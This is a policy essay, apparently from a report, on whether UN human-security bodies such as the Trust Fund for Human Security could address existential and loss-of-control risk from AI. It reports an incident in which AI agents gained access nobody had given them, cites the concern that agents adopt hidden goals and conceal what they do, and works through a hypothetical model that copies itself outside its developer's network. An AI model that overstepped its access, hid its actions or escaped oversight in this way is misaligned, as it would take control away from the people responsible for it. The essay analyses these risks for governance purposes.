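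Bengio said that all three conditions (capability, goal and environment) had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. Removing any one of them should prevent the harm, but some are harder to remove than others. Better network security would make the environment safer, and the panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. The panel was more worried about the goal, because current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Capability is increasing because developers compete to increase it. Critics such as Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think the panel blamed the technology for a failure of corporate oversight (*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, 2026).

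The incident shows that the early steps towards loss of control can already happen, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them. People stopped them, so the incident is not evidence that an AI system could resist a determined effort by companies and governments. The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might occur, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It also warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. An institution that waited for the panel to give a date would therefore have no basis for acting.

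### Could slow adoption buy time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer timescale, with AI's large economic and social effects taking decades, as electricity's did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change.

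Some of the UN panel's evidence supports the view that AI will change the economy gradually. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised productivity, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Danish data show almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages, although young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15 percent. People have adopted conversational AI very quickly, and more than a billion now use it every week, but using a chatbot is a smaller change than reorganising a hospital around AI.

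This argument is stronger for economic upheaval than for loss of control. OpenAI was still training and testing the agents in the summer incident, so they caused harm before any customer had adopted them. An escaped system could do more damage in a country that had already connected AI to its power grid and payment systems, so slow adoption would limit the damage. But it also delays defences. The panel reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Organisations that take years to reorganise around AI may also be slow to repair such flaws, and an attacker needs only one that remains unrepaired.

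### Harm that builds up gradually

An existential catastrophe might also build up gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation and economic disruption weaken institutions over time, until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

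Some of these smaller harms have begun. The UN panel describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. It cites research that found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in one year. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In experiments, false claims by AI models were as persuasive as true ones.

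The panel considers this a threat to democracy but does not call it existential. Societies have recovered from propaganda, censorship and the fall of governments, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain why they could not recover again. Concentrated power might prevent it. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and a government with sufficiently capable surveillance might be able to suppress every movement for reform, though the evidence on deepfakes doesn't establish that it could.

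If Kasirzadeh is right, the date of AGI matters less than it seems, because today's systems could already be contributing to the catastrophe. People might also fail to notice when recovery becomes impossible. A unit that watched only for a dramatic loss of control would miss this gradual damage. Human-security bodies might see parts of it early, because weakened courts and elections harm people's political security long before they threaten humanity.

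### Three measures of time

People disagree about whether AI is a long-term threat partly because "long-term" can describe when harm could occur, when prevention must begin, or how long the consequences last. Longtermists care about extinction mainly because it is permanent, but that does not mean it is far off. The table compares AI with three other threats on each measure.

| Threat | When harm could occur | When prevention must begin | How long the consequences last |
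|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Small incidents have occurred; the date of severe loss of control is unknown, but could be within years | Now, before developers train and release more capable systems | From hours, if people regain control, to permanent |
| Large asteroid | Any year, with a very low probability | Years or decades before impact, to find and deflect it | Years of disrupted climate, or permanent if humanity dies out |
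| Climate change | Already under way, and worsening over decades | Decades before the worst harm | Centuries or longer |
| Engineered pandemic | Any year, with an uncertain probability | Before an outbreak, since vaccines and monitoring take time to develop | Years, or permanent if civilisation never recovers |

Asteroids fit the usual picture of a long-term threat well. Ord puts the chance of an existential impact within a century at about one in a million, and astronomers can calculate the paths of large asteroids decades ahead. A permanent office could catalogue them and review the catalogue every year, and working slowly would do little harm. An engineered pandemic is more like AI. The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, though it says the extent of this risk remains uncertain.

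Climate change differs again, because the delay between cause and harm is long and fairly well understood. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and countries take decades to replace power stations and vehicles. With AI, clear evidence of a danger may appear so soon before the danger itself that decision-makers can't act in time. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". For example, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy, so any test for dangerous abilities has to come before publication.

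Prevention also has to start earlier because institutions take time to build. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and the preliminary report appeared in July 2026. That was quick by UN standards, but at METR's current rate, AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that time. The panel only assesses evidence, and a treaty with inspections would take longer to negotiate. If governments thought they might need such a treaty in 2030, they would have to begin well before anyone could say whether Hassabis and Legg were right.

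### If AI is urgent, why do governments hesitate?

Short-termism is a good explanation for neglecting harm in the distant future. At the 7 percent discount rate that Shulman and Thornley used, a dollar of damage counts for about 3 cents today if it occurs in fifty years, and 71 cents if it occurs in five. Officials who use that rate should still care a great deal about a catastrophe in 2031 if they believe it is reasonably likely.

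Politicians may still have little political reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, even if it could happen soon. If Ord's 10 percent risk from AI were spread evenly over a century, the chance of a catastrophe in any four-year term would be about 0.4 percent. If it were spread over the next ten years instead, the chance would be about 4 percent. That is about the same as for a disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance, which a president can already ignore, probably without consequences. A shorter horizon therefore weakens the claim that politicians neglect AI because the threat is distant, but they would not get much more credit for preventing a disaster.

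Other obstacles, including the race between rival countries and companies, have nothing to do with the distant future. Another is that the people with the best information have a stake in the decision. The panel points out that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. A minister who cared about the year 2100 would still struggle to find out what an unreleased model can do.

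The pace of AI progress affects the choice of institution. Strategic foresight, the organised study of possible futures, is useful when a study can be finished in time to influence decisions. An office that took two years to prepare scenarios for 2050 could contribute to planning for climate change or asteroids. But if METR's trend held, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in those two years, so the office's account of AI would be out of date by the time it was published.

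Governments can take a short horizon into account without being certain of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a body that can revise its assessment every few months loses little beyond staff time. If they are wrong, a slow office may produce its first advice too late. The UN panel published its brief about two months after the OpenAI incident ended, which suggests that a UN-backed body can move fast enough when it has specialists and a narrow subject. But the panel relied on what the two companies disclosed and on an investigation by METR, and a foresight unit without its own access would also depend on others.

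## What do the UN's human-security bodies do about AI today?

The UN's human-security bodies treat AI mostly as a cause of fraud, disinformation and inequality. They fund small programmes that help people, usually in poorer countries, protect themselves. None of the digital programmes they describe publicly is about keeping control of an advanced AI system, and their rules would make such a programme very difficult to run.

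### What governments agreed in 2012

The main rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), better known as resolution 66/290, which governments adopted by consensus on 10 September 2012. They agreed that human security is an approach to help states deal with "widespread and cross-cutting challenges" to their people's survival, livelihood and dignity. They also referred to "current and emerging threats". An AI catastrophe would fit that description, so the subject is within bounds. The difficulty lies in what governments allowed the UN to do about it:

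- The UN supports governments "upon their request", and each government keeps the main responsibility for its own citizens.
- Human security does not involve force, the threat of force or any other coercive measure.
- It creates no new legal obligations for states, and the UN must respect their sovereignty and stay out of their domestic affairs.
- Projects that the Trust Fund for Human Security pays for should have the recipient state's consent and fit its national strategies.

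These limits rest on national ownership, the principle that each government leads the response on its own territory. They probably helped to win the consensus. UN News (2012) reported that Jordan's representative, who introduced the text on behalf of Japan and other supporters, stressed that human security was distinct from the responsibility to protect, under which other countries may step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. A government that feared intervention could therefore support human security without giving anything up.

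National ownership causes few problems in a drought, because the families who need help live under the government that has to agree to it, and that government usually wants the money. But an AI model trained in one country could endanger people in every other, and the UN would most need the consent of the country where the developer works. Other governments can ask for help at home, but they cannot ask the UN to act on the developer.

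### A small team with one main donor

The UN Human Security Unit, set up in May 2004, manages the Trust Fund and promotes the human-security approach across the UN. It began in the UN's humanitarian office and moved to the Executive Office of the Secretary-General in April 2014, according to a yearly evaluation of payments to international bodies by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). UN Talent's *Finance and Budget Officer* (2023), a copy of a UN job advertisement, describes a similar arrangement, in which the Executive Office guides the Unit's work and another department provides administrative support. The Unit therefore works close to the UN's top leadership.

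The Unit is also very small. Its own page gives no staff number, but Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted six people at the end of 2014. According to a later review by the ministry, the Fund received 101 joint applications in fiscal 2016, up from 63 two years earlier. If the team was still the same size, that was about 17 applications per person. The job advertised in 2023 involved checking budgets and financial reports, on an initial one-year appointment that the UN would renew only if it had the funds.

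The Fund depends on voluntary contributions, which donors cannot reserve for a particular cause. Its public overview and FAQs do not give its current yearly income. The best available figure is from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019), which budgeted 767 million yen for the Fund in fiscal 2019, or about $7 million at 108 yen to the dollar. Japan supplied all contributions in 2018, so the Fund's total income was probably close to $7 million a year at that time.

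Japan used to give far more. Prime Minister Obuchi announced the Fund in December 1998, and *The United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security* (2021), by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a contribution of about 6.6 billion yen for fiscal 1999. The yearly amount had fallen to 1.238 billion yen by fiscal 2010 and 811 million yen by fiscal 2012, according to the ministry's spending review (2013). The 2019 figure is almost 90 percent below the 1999 figure.

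Japan's contributions also pay for the Unit itself, so if Japan cut them, the Unit could lose staff as well as programmes. Other donors may be slow to make up the difference. The Trust Fund's *Rethinking Housing through Human Security* (2026) cites estimates that international aid fell by 23 percent in 2025 and could fall another 7 percent in 2026.

### How the Fund spends its money

Since 1999 the Fund has supported 325 programmes in more than 110 countries and reached more than 108 million people, according to its overview for donors, *A Fund for our times and tomorrow's challenges*. That is about 12 programmes a year. If the Fund approved that many in fiscal 2016, it accepted roughly one application in eight.

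Many of the people counted as reached must have had only slight contact with a programme, such as receiving a flood warning. Japan's contributions up to fiscal 2019 come to about $440 million and partners have added $116 million, which together is only around $5 for each person reached.

The Fund gives seed money and expects its partners to provide the rest. The UN Trust Fund for Human Security's *FAQs* (2026) describe two kinds of programme, which it calls windows:

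| | Window I: operational programmes | Window II: awareness programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Direct benefits to people in a country or region | Tools, strategies and knowledge for governments and the UN |
| Usual length | Two to three years | 18 to 24 months |
| Most the Fund will pay | $1 million, or $2 million in exceptional cases | $300,000 |
| Money from partners | Enough to bring the total to at least $5–6 million | Some, with no minimum |

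Partners can be governments, foundations, companies or other parts of the UN, and they may contribute goods or staff time instead of cash. In the overview's example, $1 million from the Fund becomes a $6 million programme. That ratio is more a goal than a typical result. The $116 million from partners averages about $360,000 per programme across all 325, although older programmes may not have needed outside money. Around 2016, the Fund paid about half of each programme's budget.

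The UN Trust Fund for Human Security does not accept proposals for larger programmes every year either. Its *2022 Call for Proposals* (2022) accepted only awareness programmes, and the fund did the same in 2023. A UN agency planning a $5 million programme on digital threats could not have applied in either year.

### AI in the Fund's programmes

The UN Trust Fund for Human Security (2026) reopened both of its funding windows in 2026 and announced a call for proposals on 17 July. It made "human security and emerging technologies" one of three priority areas for operational programmes, alongside protracted vulnerability and the links between humanitarian aid, development and peace. The UN Trust Fund for Human Security (2025) has also added an eighth dimension of human security, "technological", to UNDP's original seven.

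The Fund made its fullest recent statement on AI on 9 July 2026, for the AI for Good Global Summit, a UN-led meeting in Geneva. It warned that rapid advances in digital technology could deepen inequality, spread disinformation and erode trust. It argued that policy should begin with people's "lived realities rather than technology itself", because vulnerable groups often gain least from new technology and bear most of the risk. It gave three examples of its own work.

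In April 2025, UNDP and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime launched a programme against cybercrime in Uzbekistan. They train police and other officials, produce teaching materials and run online safety campaigns, and they aim to teach more than 100,000 people to recognise online threats. Reported cases of online fraud, gambling and harassment among people aged 14 to 30 there rose from 20,000 in 2022 to more than 30,000 in 2023. Financial losses rose from $8.5 million to $25 million, roughly doubling the average loss per reported case to about $800. AI can make online fraud cheaper and more convincing, but the programme covers cybercrime in general.

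The programme in Viet Nam comes closest to addressing AI. UNDP and the UN Population Fund ran it for 18 months and held a closing event in August 2026. Hundreds of young people helped write a toolkit on online safety, and the agencies prepared a handbook for policymakers. The work covered AI-generated content and deepfake abuse, to which women and girls are especially exposed. The Fund says the programme directly benefited more than 100,000 students and young people and 500 policymakers, and it expects the materials to reach up to two million young people by the end of 2026. More than 90 percent of the young people surveyed reported physical symptoms they linked to heavy use of digital devices, though this finding concerns screen use more than AI.

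In Niger, the UN's project-services agency and the Resident Coordinator's Office are building a shared data platform called ILLIMI. Six national institutions and 22 UN bodies have agreed on common indicators of insecurity and on rules for sharing information. Local people will report what is happening in their communities so that officials can respond before food shortages or violence get worse. The Fund included ILLIMI in its statement for the AI summit but did not mention any use of AI in the platform.

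The Fund reports these programmes mostly by counting people trained, tools produced and institutions involved. These counts show that the work took place, but not whether it reduced fraud in Uzbekistan. To find that out, the agencies would need to compare losses among people who took the training with losses among similar people who did not.

The Fund's guidelines, FAQs and overview, and its news updates from December 2024 to October 2026, do not mention human extinction or loss of control over AI. The overview mentions AI only as a source of disinformation, alongside widening digital divides. The Fund might still accept a proposal on these subjects, since "emerging technologies" is a broad phrase. But operational programmes have to bring concrete benefits to vulnerable communities, and a UN agency could show this much more easily for a course on online fraud than for research on whether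 an AI system will resist being switched off.

### A model begins to escape

Suppose that on 5 December 2026, engineers at an AI company discover that a model has copied itself to computers outside the company's network. They do not know how many copies exist or what the copies are doing. Nobody has been harmed so far. UN officials want to use the Trust Fund to investigate and contain the problem.

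The UN Trust Fund for Human Security takes applications only from UN organisations that follow the UN's financial rules. The company could not apply, and neither could a government's AI safety institute, a university or the engineers who raised the alarm. The Fund's *Guidelines* (2016), since replaced by a newer edition, allowed the Secretary-General to name an outside recipient in exceptional cases. More probably, UNDP or the UN's telecommunications agency would have to take the lead and then find people who understood the model.

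The agency would write a concept note of 8 to 12 pages, and the UN Resident Coordinator, the most senior UN development official in the country, would submit it. The UN has a Resident Coordinator in China but none in the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based. For a regional programme, the head of a UN regional commission could submit the note instead.

The country's government would then have to consent. If it was alarmed, it would already be using its own police, courts and security services, and an extra million dollars would hardly matter. If it wanted to protect a valuable company or keep the incident secret, it could refuse, and the application would fail. Neighbouring countries would have no vote, even if copies of the model were running on their computers.

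Even with consent, the plan would break several of the Fund's rules. Under the 2016 guidelines, the Fund does not pay for stand-alone research, for emergency help that leaves communities unable to sustain themselves, or for programmes that spend much of their budget on staff. Applicants must also avoid "costly foreign expertise". An investigation into an escaped model would be urgent research by expensive specialists, many from abroad.

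A different proposal might succeed. UN agencies in a neighbouring country could offer to help hospitals, water companies and local officials keep working if their computer networks failed. That would benefit identifiable communities, and the neighbouring government could consent to it, but it would not remove the escaped copies.

The application would also take a long time:

| Step | Who acts | Time |
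|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next yearly call | The Fund | About a year, because the 2026 call closed on 4 December |
| Review the concept note | Human Security Unit | Up to two months |
| Write a full proposal, with evidence of partners' funding | UN agency and its partners | Not stated |
| Review the full proposal | Human Security Unit and a review committee | Not stated |
| Approve the programme | Executive Office of the Secretary-General | Not stated |
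| Authorise spending | UN Controller | Not stated |
| Release the first payment | The Fund, after both sides sign a financial agreement | Not stated |

The Fund does not accept submissions between calls. If the next call follows the same calendar, the Unit would finish reading the concept note in about February 2028, 14 months after the engineers' discovery. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete would have grown about fifteenfold by then. If the engineers had made the discovery a few weeks earlier, they could have met the December deadline, but they would still have faced up to two months of review and then five more steps.

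The Unit would never gain any power over the developer. It could not demand the company's records, inspect its data centres, order it to stop training or make cloud-computing companies shut down the copies. Money for a programme would not change this, because governments excluded coercion and new legal obligations from human security in 2012. Only the governments with authority over the companies could give such orders.

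The Unit could help quickly by passing on a warning. It works under the Secretary-General's office, and the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring threats to international peace before the Security Council. But any other part of the UN could pass on the same warning, and the Unit would first need someone to tell it about the incident.

The Fund's yearly call and several rounds of review are sensible ways to protect public money in a three-year programme on irrigation or local policing, but the Fund was not designed to respond to emergencies. UN officials could speed up the review or ask the Fund to accept urgent applications at any time. Removing the need for consent or creating powers over a company would require a new decision by governments.

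### The case for keeping the present arrangement

A defender of the present bodies can argue that they do work people will need whatever happens with AI, and that few others do it. This argument doesn't require the bodies to be able to stop an escaping AI system.

Part of that work is early warning. In Nepal's Koshi River Basin, UN agencies sent flood warnings to more than 50,000 people and helped over 5,200 households restart food production soon after the flood. The programme won one of the first Human Security Awards in June 2026. A flood warning system could also be used to warn people that a payment network had failed or that a video of their president was fake. It would not detect a dangerous model inside a company's data centre, but it could limit the harm if such a model disrupted services people rely on.

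Local institutions could help in the same way. In central Nigeria, where years of conflict between farmers and herders had displaced hundreds of thousands of people, a Fund programme helped set up a peace forum, with committees in every settlement to handle disputes. A similar programme in Côte d'Ivoire's Gbêkê region resolved 69 community disputes. People who already trust a local committee can check rumours with it, which becomes more useful as AI makes false evidence easier to produce. The Fund also argues in its June 2026 article on "principled pragmatism" that people are more likely to cooperate with security measures they consider fair. This is plausible, but the Fund selected its own successes as examples, and none of these programmes has faced a crisis caused by AI.

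Governments also accept these bodies. Colombia included a chapter on human security in its national development plan for 2022–2026, and Niger's institutions agreed to share data with 22 UN bodies. Governments would probably be less willing to accept a UN office that demanded to inspect computer systems. Such cooperation takes years to build, and governments could withdraw it if they saw human security as a way to police their technology companies.

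Governments have accepted the idea of human security, but it has cost them very little. They adopted the 2012 resolution by consensus, yet six years later all of the Fund's contributions came from Japan. In early 2026 the Fund and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held meetings with senior officials and researchers in Stockholm, Helsinki and Oslo. Participants agreed that human security was more relevant than ever, but said that governments had not matched this with consistent action or investment. The Unit has access to ministries because every state accepts its mandate, but it has little to offer them because almost no state funds its work.

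The defence is stronger on the harms that AI causes now. Fraud, deepfake abuse and disinformation already affect many people, and they do the most damage to those least able to protect themselves. UN agencies know how to run training courses, advise ministries and work with schools, but they have no comparable experience with the inner workings of AI laboratories. If the Unit still has about six staff, assigning two to loss of control would take a third of the team away from work it knows how to do, and two people could not match the specialists at AI companies or government safety institutes.

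Even for these present harms, the Fund is far too small to do more than show what might work. Young people in Uzbekistan reported losing $25 million to online crime in 2023, more than three times what Japan budgeted for the entire Fund in 2019. The Fund says governments and larger donors should copy its successful programmes. Whether they do will depend on better evidence that the programmes reduce harm and on shrinking aid budgets.

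## Can human security be extended to the survival of humanity?

Anyone putting an existential-risk unit inside a human-security body would first have to say whose security it protects. Gasper lists the security of the human species and of human individuals as separate definitions of human security. Most measures that protect one also protect the other, but some don't. A refuge for a few thousand survivors could save the species even if nearly everyone else died, while a drought programme saves individuals but barely affects the species' chance of survival.

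AI could also undermine human security without threatening humanity's survival. If an AI system took permanent control but kept everyone fed, healthy and safe from violence, a policy aimed only at survival would have succeeded. It would still have failed by the standards of human security, because people would have lost their political freedom and much of their dignity.

Gasper's own account is compatible with both definitions. Gasper treats security as keeping people above a minimum in each basic area of life, and pays special attention to tipping points beyond which a person or a whole society collapses. Extinction would be the most extreme such collapse. The meaning of "security" has also broadened before. Daase (2010), in *National, Societal, and Human Security*, traces about fifty years of change in whose security people meant, which issues they included and how much of the world they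 considered. Morrissey (2023), in *Envisioning Security for a More-Than-Human World*, a background paper for UNDP, would broaden it further to cover non-human life. Past usage therefore doesn't rule out a concept of security that covers all humanity, and the dispute is over whether such a concept would do more good than harm.

### Sears's "existential security"

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, thought that human security and national security both had serious limitations as responses to threats to human survival. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) therefore proposed a third framework, in which humankind is the thing protected and its survival is the core value. He used "existential security" to mean a type of security policy, whereas other writers use it for a condition in which total existential risk is low and stays low.

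The framework covers threats that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction, so it excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. The tribute *Nathan Sears* lists artificial general intelligence among these threats, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change. For protection, Sears looked to a wide range of capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience. Restraint suits human-made threats because governments can agree to limit their weapons. The actors are states and global political institutions, and the time frame spans generations.

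The table compares Sears's framework with the usual forms of national and human security.

| Element | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The state and its territory | Individuals and communities | Humankind as a whole |
| Core value | The state's survival and independence | Survival, livelihood and dignity | The survival of humanity |
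| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, repression, violence and disasters | Human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species |
| Means | Armed force, deterrence and alliances | Protection, empowerment and development | Broad capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
| Main actors | National governments and their armed forces | Governments, UN agencies and local organisations | States and global political institutions |
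| Time frame | Usually years to decades | Usually daily life and the next few years | Several generations |

Sears warned that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse. Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example, because a government protects its own state by accepting some chance of a war that destroys everyone. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and cites fifteen war games about a US-China conflict over Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Fifteen games cannot establish how likely that outcome is, but they show how players pursuing national aims can reach it. Governments racing for a lead in AI could similarly increase a shared danger.

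Lewis-Jones also raises a difficulty for Sears, arguing that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. If so, a new framework cannot simply replace national security. Its supporters would have to persuade existing defence and foreign ministries, but a human-security body usually deals with other parts of government, such as health and development.

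### Who would speak for humanity?

In *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) credit Sears with the first explicit account of what "security" should mean in the study of existential risk, but they worry about what governments might do with it. Sears drew on securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a security matter presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and so helps to justify exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry ask what happens when the valuable thing is all of humanity.

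They think important differences between people would be overlooked. "Humanity" suggests a single population with a single interest, but people contribute to extreme risks and suffer from them very unequally. For example, a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, while everyone shares the danger. Hobson and Corry add that, in the past, those who spoke for humanity or civilisation often excluded others as "savages".

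Hobson and Corry also fear that security measures would lose their limits. They define a threat as direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible. Those conditions can include almost anything. For AI, they might include a chip shipment, a published paper or a student's experiment. Hobson and Corry cite Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as a warning that this reasoning can lead to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they have done anything.

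Power would go to whoever could define humanity's interest and choose how to protect it. Hobson and Corry expect this to be already powerful states and officials. They warn that existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite", with dominant states presenting their own interests as everyone's. They note that governments have already justified wars and interventions in the name of protecting human life.

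The complaint about treating humanity as one has little force against Sears's framework when the threat is extinction. Extinction would spare nobody, so a policy against it does not have to decide who counts as human. The complaint is stronger for the collapse of civilisation, which Sears also included, because a collapse would hurt some people far more than others and officials would have to decide which institutions to save first. Even if prevention benefited everyone equally, its burdens would fall unevenly.

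Sears can also answer part of the fear about unlimited powers, because mutual restraint begins with the states that create the danger. An agreement to limit the largest AI training runs would mainly bind the United States, China and a handful of companies, and inspectors could check it at a limited number of data centres without watching the whole population. Engineered pandemics are a harder case, because a small laboratory might be enough to create one, so effective monitoring would have to reach much further. AI could also become harder to monitor if dangerous models became cheap to train or if developers published their weights.

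Sears has no comparable answer on who decides. A later article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, argues that humanity's ability to destroy itself has overturned established ideas about security and survival. That is a reason for a new policy, but it leaves open who should control it. The actors in Sears's framework, states and global political institutions, are the same ones that Hobson and Corry distrust. But Hobson and Corry end with questions for researchers and propose no institution. If nobody may act for humanity, national governments, which also have partial interests, will keep making the decisions.

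In *Paradigm Change to Human Security*, Jacobs and Ramanathan describe an idea from the World Academy of Art and Science for a global platform that would track public opinion and might eventually hold worldwide referendums. They accept that the results would have no legal authority under the present system. The platform could still show whether people in poorer countries wanted the protection that others were proposing on their behalf.

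Human security deals with the problem of power differently, by ruling out coercion. A unit bound by the 2012 rules could hardly become a global police force, but it could not restrain an AI company either. Hobson and Corry's worry applies much more to an institution strong enough to control AI than to a small unit in the UN Secretariat.

### Nurse's Human Security Council

Nurse wants to work inside human security and strengthen it with several new institutions. The governance framework has four main parts:

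- A Human Security Council that reports to the UN General Assembly. Senior leaders would co-chair it, with representatives from different regions, UN organisations, scientific bodies, young people and civil society.
- A global strategy that ranks existential threats and gives each organisation responsibilities, deadlines, resources and indicators of progress. It might include a yearly review of how crises interact.
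- An emergency platform that uses digital technology to combine information about global risks, identify critical thresholds and give early warning.
- A declaration on the well-being of future generations, with a commissioner to see that international agreements and programmes take account of it.

Nurse argues that "relatively minor but strategic adjustments" to existing arrangements could produce a working response. This is legally plausible because the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies by resolution, without a Charter amendment, as it did with the Human Rights Council in 2006. Governments also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024. But most General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to states, and a council created this way would have the same limit unless governments gave it further powers by treaty. Nurse does not specify a budget,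 a staff size or a way to make governments comply.

The article is inconsistent about how much has to change. Elsewhere in it, Nurse calls for a "significant paradigm shift" and a transformation of international security. Jacobs and Ramanathan, writing in the same journal, *Cadmus*, argue that incremental changes cannot deal with existential crises and that global institutions must have the authority to represent humanity as a whole. They are probably right that Nurse's council would lack authority over powerful states. Yet they acknowledge that those states have limited UN reform for decades, which is a good reason to try Nurse's more modest measures first.

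AI has only a minor place in Nurse's framework. Nurse calls its hazards "as yet undetermined" and gives a few lines to disinformation, weaponised drones and the possibility that AI, nanotechnology and quantum computing could disrupt the internet beyond anyone's control. The framework lists AI under "Prosperity", next to digital technology. Nurse prioritises climate change and biodiversity loss, because people need a habitable planet before they can have any other kind of security.

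A council built on this plan would therefore know what to do about climate change sooner than about AI. Climate scientists can tell an emergency platform which temperatures to watch for, but governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI, such as a capability level at which developers must stop. The platform's staff would first have to devise one.

Nurse's three levels of prevention, borrowed from public health, transfer to AI more easily than other parts of the framework. Primary prevention stops a hazard from arising, which for AI would mean not building a system that nobody can control. Secondary prevention catches a hazard early, which would mean detecting an escaped system while people could still shut it down. Tertiary prevention limits the damage, which would mean keeping hospitals and water supplies running if people could not shut the system down. Human-security bodies have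 relevant experience mainly at the tertiary level.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Limiting the damage may be worth more than it seems. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. Societies can also collapse slowly, as a fairly small shock meets weaknesses that people have ignored for years. They express the risk as a product of three factors:

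**Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure**

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society's institutions, laws, economy or technology that makes the danger harder to survive. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard, but it puts people at risk only if their buildings could collapse (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure).

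Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody acted, or because somebody acted carelessly or wanted the weakness to exist. Their example of a deliberate vulnerability is an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in important software and keeps it secret to use against rivals. An escaped AI system might find the same flaw.

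The best argument for involving human-security bodies is that they can reduce vulnerability and exposure, even though they have no power over the hazard. If the three factors really multiply, halving a society's vulnerability reduces the risk by as much as halving the hazard. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is less vulnerable to a network failure, and a water company that keeps its pumps off the internet is less exposed to one. UN agencies could help with both, and neither task requires an AI developer's consent.

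The argument applies well to the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes. Liu and colleagues add that unemployment, propaganda and automated cyberattacks could leave governments unable to cooperate against dangers unrelated to AI. Work on fraud or disinformation might therefore also help humanity survive in the long term, though nobody has measured how much.

It carries over less well to a capable AI system that escapes, because such a system, unlike an earthquake, can look for weak points. A network might have ten flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. If an AI system has a 1 percent chance of exploiting each flaw, independently, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Repairing five of the flaws cuts this to 4.9 percent, so halving the vulnerability roughly halves the risk, as the formula implies. For a system with a 30 percent chance at each flaw, the same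 repairs cut the risk only from 97 percent to 83 percent.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any intruder that can keep trying. The more capable the intruder, the less each repair helps, until fixing the last few flaws matters more than fixing all the others. Resilience is therefore most useful against AI systems that are only moderately good at breaking in. The agents in the 2026 incident at OpenAI may have been like this, since the UN's scientific panel concluded that the companies had neglected basic cybersecurity.

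Liu and colleagues accept a limit of this sort, excluding a few hazards so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. They do not put AI in this group. A superintelligent system that meant to kill everyone might belong there. If so, only work on the hazard itself would help.

They also warn that a simple technical fix can give politicians an excuse to stop looking for other solutions. The same could happen with resilience. A government might pay for backup generators and public information campaigns, announce that it had dealt with AI risk, and leave its AI companies alone.

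### A unit that nobody has designed

No one appears to have published a detailed proposal for a dedicated existential-risk unit inside the UN Human Security Unit or UNDP. The idea has no agreed list of tasks, no staffing plan and no reporting line.

The UN has shown some interest in existential risk. UNDP's 2020 *Human Development Report* included a seven-page piece by Ord, who hoped to start a conversation connecting existential risk with human development, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. In May 2022, UNDP held a "strategy lab" on existential risk and responsibility and published a synthesis (UNDP, 2022). But the piece and the event do not amount to a programme, and neither gave anyone a continuing responsibility.

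UNDP's more recent *Development at Risk* (2025) argues that countries need to plan their development around complex, interconnected risks. In June 2026, UNDP announced a partnership with the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment to run workshops for UNDP's headquarters and country offices (UNDP, 2026). A dedicated unit could build on this, but the work so far aims to help countries anticipate and respond to crises, which is a broader task than preventing extinction.

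The UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) may be a better host for a dedicated unit than either human-security body. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* is about AI and biotechnology, and places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework, a 2015–2030 agreement on reducing disaster risk. A unit there could build on this agreement, which already covers technological hazards.

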